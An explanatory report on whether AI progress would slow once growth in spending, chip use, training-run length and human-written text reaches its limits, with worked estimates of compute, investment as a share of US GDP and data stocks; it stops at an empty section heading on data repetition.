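# AI Progress After Spending and Data Growth Reach Their Limits

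## What drives AI progress, and what it means for a driver to run out

Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers through training, in which the network makes predictions about text, images or other data, and software adjusts the numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. Neural networks have improved quickly for more than a decade. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) attributes this progress to more computing power, more data and better algorithms, all of which cost money.

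Part of that growth came from using a larger share of finite resources. Developers have spent a rising fraction of the economy's output on computing and used a rising fraction of the text that people have written. Neither fraction can pass 100%, and in practice both would stop well short. Growth also comes from chips that make each calculation cheaper and methods that need fewer calculations, and these improvements have no obvious ceiling of that sort. The remaining questions are which inputs are bounded, what happened to other technologies when their funding stopped rising, and what a slowdown implies for forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive.

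### Training compute and scaling laws

Researchers count computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models (the largest of their time) has grown 5× a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

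When training compute increases tenfold, a model's performance tends to improve by a predictable amount. Scaling laws are the fitted curves that describe this pattern. Bengio and colleagues note that it has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though they call it an empirical regularity that may break down at untested scales. Scaling laws also predict technical measures, not commercial value. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted.

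One such technical measure is pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text after the first and broadest stage of its training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that better prediction underlies the advances in AI and published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He pointed out that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and act as an assistant.

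By this measure, progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. No slowdown from exhausted inputs had begun by the end of 2026.

### Dollars and FLOP

A developer buys training compute with money, so for any training run

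training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Training compute equals spending times FLOP per dollar, by definition. FLOP per dollar depends on the chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the developer uses, and the price of an hour on the chip. Epoch AI uses these same quantities to convert FLOP into dollars. Consider a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and suppose, for illustration, that the training software achieves 40% of the peak and an hour costs two dollars. A dollar then buys about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about 140 million dollars. Using twice as many chips, or training for twice as many months, would double both the bill and the training compute, so both count as spending. Faster or cheaper chips raise price-performance, which is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys.

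Because the quantities multiply, their growth factors multiply too. On Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs rise 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49×, which makes 5.2×, close to the 5× measured directly. The older figures in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, fit less well. Costs rose 2.5× a year and performance per dollar 1.3×, which makes about 3.3×, against measured growth of 4–5×. The multiplication holds by definition, so the mismatch presumably arises because the trends cover different models, chips and years. It suggests that nobody knows these rates very precisely.

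### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same computation. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a given capability requires less training compute. Bengio and colleagues point out that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on a range of tests. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), if efficiency improves about 3× a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.

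Algorithmic progress can reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance or produce a better model with the same computation, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because cleaner or better-chosen training data also reduces the computation required. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the improvement.

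Multiplying the two quantities gives

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed, using older methods, to match a newer model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that training compute rose roughly 10,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). Efficiency gains of 3× a year over those four years contributed a further factor of about 80, making the rise in effective compute 800,000-fold. Improvements that developers made after the initial training bring the total closer to ten-million-fold.

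Effective compute is the product of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale its growth is the sum of theirs, and we can calculate what fraction each contributes. A logarithmic scale is also sensible for measuring progress because, under the scaling laws, each further step in performance requires multiplying compute by some factor.

A known weakness of effective compute is that it includes some efficiency gains that help developers catch up with existing models but would not advance the frontier. For example, a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation, and come near the large model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. This registers as a big efficiency gain, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let the developer surpass the large model by spending as much as the large model cost.

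### One-time and compounding inputs

A one-time input has grown by taking a larger share of something bounded, so its growth must end. A compounding input can keep growing by a roughly constant percentage without taking a larger share of anything. The test is whether the input's share has to rise for next year's growth to match this year's.

The length of a training run is a clear example of a one-time input. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a run much longer than nine months is not worthwhile, because a rival who starts later, with better chips and methods, overtakes it. If the trend continued, runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. However, *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about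 two months, so run length may stop growing well before it reaches the limit.

The supply of chips limits the growth of training compute, even though the supply is itself growing. *AI in 2030* reports that training compute grows 4–5× a year, while the installed capacity of leading AI chips grows 2.3×. Training compute grows faster because each frontier run uses a larger share of the world's chips than the last. A frontier run used about 2.5% of them while it was in progress, so that share can grow at most fortyfold. At these rates, it would reach 100% in roughly five to seven years. No developer owns all the chips, so the practical limit is closer. After that, training compute could still grow, but only as fast as the stock of chips.

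The same arithmetic applies to spending. If AI developers spent 1% of an economy's output on training and that share grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach 98% in five years. The supply of existing text is also limited, although developers can add other kinds of data.

Price-performance counts as a compounding input because a buyer with a flat budget still gets the gain. Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That rate is an average over uneven growth, since performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Physical limits or a shortage of good ideas can slow a compounding input, but its growth doesn't depend on taking a larger share of a limited total. Algorithmic efficiency provisionally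 counts as a compounding input too.

### What happens when spending stops growing

Suppose that spending grows 2.5× a year, price-performance 1.4× and algorithmic efficiency 3×. These are round numbers in the neighbourhood of published estimates.

| Input | Growth per year | Logarithm of growth (base 10) | Share of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.5× | 0.40 | 39% |
| Price-performance | 1.4× | 0.15 | 14% |
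| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 0.48 | 47% |
| Effective compute | 10.5× | 1.02 | 100% |

If spending stops growing and nothing else changes, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2× a year. The base-10 logarithm of 4.2 is 0.62, so progress continues at 61% of its former pace. A thousandfold increase in effective compute then takes 4.8 years instead of 2.9. If spending instead grows with the economy at 3% a year, the pace is only slightly higher, at 62%.

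Algorithmic efficiency is the largest entry in the table and the least certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of it, all near 3–4× a year. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. If spending stopped growing, the dashboard's current rates for spending and price-performance imply that progress would continue at 68% of its previous pace under Epoch's best guess, 47% at the bottom of the interval, and 77% at the top.

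Some recent evidence suggests that efficiency plays a large role in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress to algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The industry's largest training runs had probably passed that mark by the end of 2025, so Anthropic was advancing the frontier without record amounts of compute. However, the statement doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the biggest ones may have used more.

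In the example, developers keep spending as much each year as they did in the peak year. Effective compute still grows because each dollar buys more than before, but it grows more slowly and falls further behind the old trend. After three years, it is 74 times its starting level, compared with nearly 1,160 times under the old trend.

A collapse in spending would set effective compute back, but would not slow its later growth compared with a plateau. If investors cut budgets by 80% in a single year and then held them there, effective compute would fall by 16% the next year (4.2 × 0.2 = 0.84), then grow 4.2× a year again. It would remain a little over a year behind where it would have been if spending had plateaued. To hold effective compute constant, spending would have to fall by 76% every year. Even then, the models that developers had already trained would remain in use.

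AI capabilities can continue to improve after spending levels off. Bengio and colleagues present a set of OECD scenarios that compare stalled AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. The worked example is different because only the budget levels off, not performance.

The 61% figure depends on the assumption that the inputs are independent, so that chips and methods keep improving at their old rates after budgets stop rising. The definition of effective compute relies on a related assumption, that a new method reduces the training compute needed for a given capability by the same factor at every scale. If the factor is larger for larger runs, a developer who stops scaling up misses part of the method's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that growth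 in compute may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms.

In the extreme case, efficiency growth slows by the same proportion as training compute growth, with growth measured in logarithms. If training compute growth slows from 3.5× a year to 1.4×, efficiency growth slows from 3× to about 1.3×, and effective compute grows 1.9× a year, or 27% of its former pace. At these growth rates, the true figure lies between 27% and 61%, depending on where algorithmic gains come from.

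## Investment as a share of the economy

AI investment was probably between 1% and 2% of US GDP in 2026. At current growth rates, that share would match the largest past investment booms within two years.

A handful of companies account for most of the investment. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), the combined capital spending (on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment) of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's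 *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

### What each measure counts

Company investment totals include warehouses as well as data centres, and cover projects worldwide. National accounts cover only domestic investment but have no separate category for AI, so economists have to infer AI investment from broader categories (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Published estimates of AI investment as a share of US GDP therefore range from under 1% to over 3%.

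The lowest estimate is from Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), which puts AI investment at about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. This figure combines spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, spending on data centre construction, and Epoch AI's estimate of spending on networking equipment. Subtracting the trend leaves out computers that businesses would have bought anyway. With those included, computing infrastructure came to about 1.5% of GDP, roughly twice its earlier average.

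Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates from company accounts that AI investment in the United States will be $581 billion in 2026 as a whole, or 1.8% of GDP. The worldwide total is about $1 trillion. The bank's economists took the capital spending of the large cloud companies and subtracted the 2022 level, because they think nearly all growth since then has gone to AI. They then added private AI developers and other companies exposed to AI, and removed investment outside the United States. They expect US AI investment to rise to 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028.

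Timing explains part of the gap between 0.8% and 1.8%. Fitzgerald's totals imply that the four big companies spent about $133 billion in the first quarter, while their plans for the year average about $182 billion a quarter. If all AI investment follows the same path, Epoch AI's 0.8% becomes about 1.1% for the full year. The remaining 0.7 points come from differences in scope and baseline. Goldman Sachs got almost the same total when it used official statistics, so the choice of categories seems to matter more than the choice between company and national accounts.

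A cruder method divides the worldwide capital spending of the largest cloud companies by US GDP. The newsletter The Overshoot gets about 2% this way for the same quarter in which Epoch AI finds 0.8%. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives 2.4% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. These ratios overstate American AI investment because the numerator includes foreign projects and spending unrelated to AI.

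The highest figure is a projection of what planned data centres would cost. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. He expects American developers to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 afterwards. The work done between 2025 and 2032 would cost $10.3 trillion, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Investment in 2025 and 2026 fell well short of that average, so the other six years would have to average more than 4%. Such estimates change quickly, and Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft put the average at 2.8%.

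| Estimate | Period | Share of US GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | AI data centres, computers and networking in the US, above trend |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | 1.8% | AI-related capital spending in the US, mostly above 2022 levels |
| Wachter and Wachter | 2026 | 2.4% | All capital spending by five companies, worldwide |
| Goldman Sachs | 2028 | 2.8% | As for 2026, forecast |
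| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Cost of the projected US buildout, including power |

These figures compare spending with GDP. AI's contribution to GDP is smaller because statisticians subtract imports, and the United States imports many of its chips and servers.

### How soon the share reaches 5%

Goldman Sachs estimates that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2–5% of GDP. If the AI share starts at 1.8% and grows 1.8× a year, close to the recent growth in the four companies' spending, it would reach 3.2% after one year and 5.8% after two. It would pass 5% after 1.7 years and 10% in under three. If spending, rather than the share, grows 1.8× a year and the economy grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the share would pass 5% after 1.9 years.

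Professional forecasters expect growth in AI investment to slow. Goldman Sachs projects that its share of the economy will grow by 39% in 2027 and only 12% in 2028. TrendForce expects growth in capital spending to fall from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. Both forecasts may be too low, since TrendForce has already raised its 2027 figure from 50% and Goldman Sachs' own strategists consider the consensus for 2027 too low. But even the higher forecasts show growth slowing within a year or two.

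A single training cluster costs much less. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the hardware for the largest training runs of 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP. It finds no compelling reason for the trend in training compute to break before then, provided that investors keep funding it.

### Cash, investors, power and chips

The large cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generate. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle, and found capital spending growing about 70% a year while operating cash flow grew about 23%. If these trends continue, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to sustain the growth in spending. Capital spending would exceed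 operating cash flow by 38% one year after overtaking it, and by 91% after two years.

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter. This roughly matched Epoch AI's trends, which had Alphabet reaching that point in early 2027 and Meta later that year, although a European fine and an inventory build-up worsened Alphabet's result. Over the preceding twelve months, the four companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. S&P Global Ratings expects six large AI builders to run negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and to recover only in 2029, according to Jiemian News' *S&P: Hyperscalers' AI infrastructure investment to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027* (2026), a report in Chinese.

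So far, outside investors have filled the gap. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon sold bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Companies also move projects off their balance sheets. Fitzgerald describes two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, in which Meta holds only a 20% stake and will pay rent once they open. Van Nieuwerburgh expects more of these arrangements and warns that they hide risk. The owner of a leased data centre may borrow heavily against it even when the tenant has little debt, and repayment then depends on a few tenants continuing to pay rent.

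Investors now have more say over the pace of investment than they did when companies funded themselves. Reuters' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) describes them weighing the returns on AI against rising financing costs. InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report *Tech giants will spend $750 billion on artificial intelligence despite a slowdown in their core business* (2026) says Alphabet's market value fell by almost $500 billion after it reported results in October 2026. Search advertising, which helps to pay for the data centres, had slowed. Reuters puts the backlog of signed contracts at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet at nearly $1.7 trillion, which is evidence of demand, although much of it may come from AI developers who themselves depend on investors.

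Supply shortages can also hold back spending. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft named electricity as the binding constraint in many places, because grid connections and permits can take several years. The Federal Reserve (2026) points to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors busy. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. But shortages can raise spending without adding compute when buyers bid up the price of a fixed supply.

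Internal cash was the first of these limits that companies reached, and they have spent past it. The next limit on spending is probably outside finance. If lenders and shareholders refused to fund any further deficits, companies would have to cut capital spending to the cash their operations bring in. Capital spending would then grow at about 23% a year on Epoch AI's trend, which is about 40% of the former pace on a logarithmic scale.

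### Why bigger projects take longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if investors remained willing to fund it. It reasoned that because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, investors would rather pay for a tenfold increase and see how the resulting products sell before deciding on the next one. They cannot judge the returns until a project is running, so if larger projects take longer to finish, the wait between decisions grows.

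Epoch AI estimated how long a company must wait at each scale:

| What the company must do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
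| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In the table, the wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars in a little over five years, around 2030. Going from $15 billion to a trillion takes slightly less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would delay the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI estimates around 2035, because each longer wait also applies to all later growth, so the delays accumulate. Average growth over the decade would then be about 1.5× a year instead of 2.2×.

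Epoch AI's best guess was a year per tenfold increase, but its discussion of the uncertainty used eight months as the central figure and called four plausible. It also gave reasons why lead times might be shorter. SpaceX's AI division, then called xAI, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the typical one to two years. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to shorten the schedule. Better tests of a model's economic value might also let investors judge the returns before a product is on sale. Epoch AI still expected longer lead times to slow compute growth, but was less sure by how much.

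The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that compute spending was growing 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic, both well above the 2.2× in the forecast. The size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is equivalent to 3.3× a year. Companies have also stopped waiting for each project to show results before committing to more spending. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald. Such commitments allow suppliers to start building early, but they increase losses if demand is lower than expected.

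None of this tests the bottom row of the table. Data centres costing tens of billions of dollars were under way before 2026, but a trillion-dollar cluster would need new chip factories, and greater commitment cannot cut their construction time from four years to one.

### One-time gains in how developers use chips

A company, like a single training run, can take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by their power. The share was probably still less than half with xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. The other chips run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other workloads.

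OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4× a year while the world's grew about 3×. If the two leaders together start with 20% of the world's compute and maintain that difference in growth, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. To sustain 4× growth after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even with cheaper chips. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Growth in the total supply does not appear to be speeding up. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023.

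Developers can also devote more of their own compute to training. Most of it goes to serving customers or to other research. Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a small part of research spending at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The lead-time article suggested that shifting compute to training could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another year or two after a company's total compute slowed.

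How much more of its compute a company can shift to its largest training run depends on the share that run already gets. A company that gives it 10% can raise that at most tenfold, and would have to stop serving customers to do so. Taking compute from experiments would also make it harder for researchers to find better methods. Companies may not want to make this shift. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

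Longer training runs offer a similar gain. A developer who went from the two-month runs in recent reports to nine months, which Epoch AI treats as the useful limit, would get a one-time 4.5-fold increase in training compute from the same chips. Epoch AI's calculation of that limit is uncertain, with an estimate of 8.6 months and a range from 6.1 to 14.2. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests an earlier version of the model behind this calculation against past runs. The lengths of those runs are consistent with all but the shortest of the proposed limits, but the data do not support the model's account of how researchers behave.

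The growth rate beyond the limit is easier to estimate than the limit itself. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that the computing power of the hardware used for frontier runs grows about 2.4× a year, while the total stock of Nvidia's chips grows 2.3×. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow to about that pace, unless developers use the hardware more efficiently or add to it faster.

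### A ceiling that did not hold

Forecasts of a compute slowdown have a poor record. The best-known is *AI and Compute* (2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times more computing power than a landmark model of 2012. It expected such growth to slow soon because training was expensive, chips were scarce, and very large models congested the connections between processors. It was almost certain that developers could not overcome all three problems well enough to keep up the pace, and wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun". It advised governments to prioritize training researchers over outspending rivals on compute.

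A 600,000-fold increase over eight years is about 5.3× a year, close to Epoch AI's measurement of 5× a year since 2020. The pace that CSET thought unsustainable has therefore continued almost unchanged. But CSET also had in mind a faster trend that OpenAI researchers had published in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5× a year, and growth has stayed below that.

The obstacles were real, but increased investment overcame them. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022 and soon had hundreds of millions of users. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. According to Wachter and Wachter, capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was flat at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023 but was on course to reach five times that in 2026. Chip makers expanded supply, and engineers learned to train on clusters of 100,000 chips. CSET had judged what was affordable before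 AI had achieved commercial success on this scale.

When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Two and a half years later, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for the United States alone was $10.3 trillion.

This record is a good reason to distrust ceilings based on what investors currently find reasonable, but it is much weaker evidence against ceilings set by the size of the economy. AI spending was a tiny fraction of GDP in 2022, so it could multiply several times without displacing much else. Another fivefold rise from Goldman Sachs' estimate for 2026 would take it to 9% of GDP.

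### Revenue and growth can raise the ceiling

AI revenue can fund further expansion if it grows large enough. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter, the company was spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A lender who considered only Anthropic's 2023 revenue would have set its borrowing limit far too low.

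Economic models can justify enormous sums on this basis. GATE, a model of how AI automation affects growth and investment, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. That is about 25 times what Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in 2026, and nearly 80% of annual US output. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI calls the prediction dubious, partly because returns are so uncertain, and notes that GATE does not explicitly model the delays in building data centres and factories. The figure is what investors would want to spend if they believed the model and could build as fast as they liked.

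Wachter and Wachter run the inference in the other direction, from what companies spend to what they must expect. In their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar earns just its required return. Before allowing for any further jumps in productivity, the best capital stock is

K = z × (α / (r + δ))^(1/(1 − α))

where z is productivity, α is capital's share of income, r is the required return and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If z doubles, the company wants twice as much capital. The other terms cancel when one compares the stock before and after, so the size of the investment surge reveals the size of the expected jump in productivity. Investment projected through 2027 implies a jump of about 2.7× in the AI sector. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance each year, for two years, of another jump of the same size. Depending on how many arrive, AI makes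 up between 8% and 39% of the economy by 2030.

The ceiling depends heavily on where in that range the AI sector falls. Investment of 5% of GDP would take more than 60% of the sector's output if the sector were 8% of the economy, but only 13% if it were 39%. However, the estimate assumes that companies are right on average about what their investment will earn. Van Nieuwerburgh cites work on another possibility, that competition for future profits leads companies to invest very heavily under great uncertainty. The spending would then reflect fear of losing to competitors as well as expected productivity, and it could collapse without the economy ever growing enough to support it.

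Efficiency gains also affect the ceiling. Epoch AI argues that companies will spend more on compute when each task needs less of it, because better methods make a large training run more rewarding and cheaper AI can take over work that people or other tools now do. The effect on spending depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something when its relative price falls. With a constant elasticity σ, halving the price of AI multiplies spending on it, relative to everything else, by 2^(σ − 1). Relative spending therefore rises 41% if σ is 1.5 and falls 29% if σ is 0.5.

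Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000 as prices collapsed. Prices kept falling after the dot-com crash, but computing's share of the economy shrank, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. AI could saturate its markets in the same way. Epoch AI expects otherwise because AI may replace labour, and wages and other compensation make up about 60% of US GDP. When it made this argument in early 2025, spending on all computing hardware was about 0.6% of GDP. Juniewicz's figure for a year later is 1.5%, so the share has moved in the direction Epoch AI predicted. But the figure measures what companies have invested, and is only weak evidence of whether customers will pay enough to justify that investment.

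If AI became good enough to compete for the whole wage bill, and the ceiling rose from 5% of GDP to 60%, spending growing at 1.8× a year would cover that twelvefold difference in 4.2 years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the economy. Epoch AI cites analyses in which AI that can replace workers in every task raises economic growth above 30% a year, which would be unprecedented. Even at 30%, spending would grow 1.3× a year instead of 1.8×.

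## The stock of human text

AI developers can draw down the stock of human-written text only once, because it grows by perhaps 0–10% a year, while the datasets used for training have more than doubled in size each year. Researchers measure text in tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model processes. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words.

### How much text there is

The best-known estimate is from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They started with the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the indexed web holds more than 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

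Much of that text is of little use for training. Experiments with quality filters suggested that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it without a significant loss of performance. But developers can also train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treated as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion, and if repetition triples that, the effective stock is about 300 trillion. This is their central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It includes the benefit of repetition, so the amount of distinct, usable text is smaller.

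Forecasting when a single training run would use the whole stock also required a growth rate for datasets. The datasets of about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024 grew 2.4× a year. A second projection assumed that datasets grow with the square root of training compute. Combining the two gave a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Developers would reach the limit sooner if they trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio of text to model size, the date moved to 2027.

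This is a forecast, and the same group has already revised it once. In 2022 they expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because they thought about half of it had to come from books, scientific papers and similar sources. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web pages work at least as well, and that training on the same text a few times does little harm. The amount of usable text therefore depends partly on what developers know how to use.

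### How much text a model needs

A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more text. The usual guide is the Chinchilla formula, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, measured on text the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to many small training runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes E as the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove, the second term as the loss added by a network too small to represent every pattern, and the third as the loss added by too little text.

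Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or roughly 6ND in total. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest at around 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, N and D both grow with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the text. If D stops growing, a developer can still enlarge the network, but the loss cannot fall below E + B/D^β, where E, B and β are constants. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that enlarging the network alone could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levelled off.

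The ratio of 20 applies to networks that use all their parameters for every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small sub-networks and each token passes through only a few. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion, or 3%, for any one token. Compute depends on the parameters in use, so such a model has much of the capacity of a large network but needs only the compute of a small one. The extra capacity shrinks the second term of the formula. Lack of text then accounts for more of the remaining loss, so the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is higher.

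In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) estimated how much text sparse models would need. He cites measurements showing that the best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times as high as in a dense model when one parameter in eight was active, and six times as high when one in 32 was. Meta had found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its Llama 3 model, so a model with one parameter in 32 active might need 240. A training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 400 trillion tokens, compared with about 115 trillion at the old ratio of 20. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to need that much text only at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than ten times as much compute.

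### Datasets in 2026

Published datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At 2.4× a year, that would have become 86 trillion by 2026, and at 3.7× a year, a faster trend that Epoch AI has also published, about 200 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports 15.5 trillion. Nesov lists 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both also from 2025. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in 2026. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 22 trillion for most of the team's models and 15.1 trillion for the largest.

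However, the developers with the most compute do not publish these numbers. V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens imply a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models is consistent with up to ten times that. If text grows with the square root of compute, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the same ratio of parameters to tokens would use about 100 trillion tokens, roughly all the distinct, usable text in the example above. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore already be close to the limit, or they may be relying on other kinds of data, but outsiders cannot tell without knowing the sizes of their datasets.

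The published figures are still compatible with the forecast. At 2.4× a year, the largest published datasets would grow from 33 trillion tokens to 300 trillion in two and a half years. At about 1.5× a year, the pace from Llama 3 to V4-Pro, this would take a little over five years, which is still within the forecast range.

### Why repetition first helps and then harms

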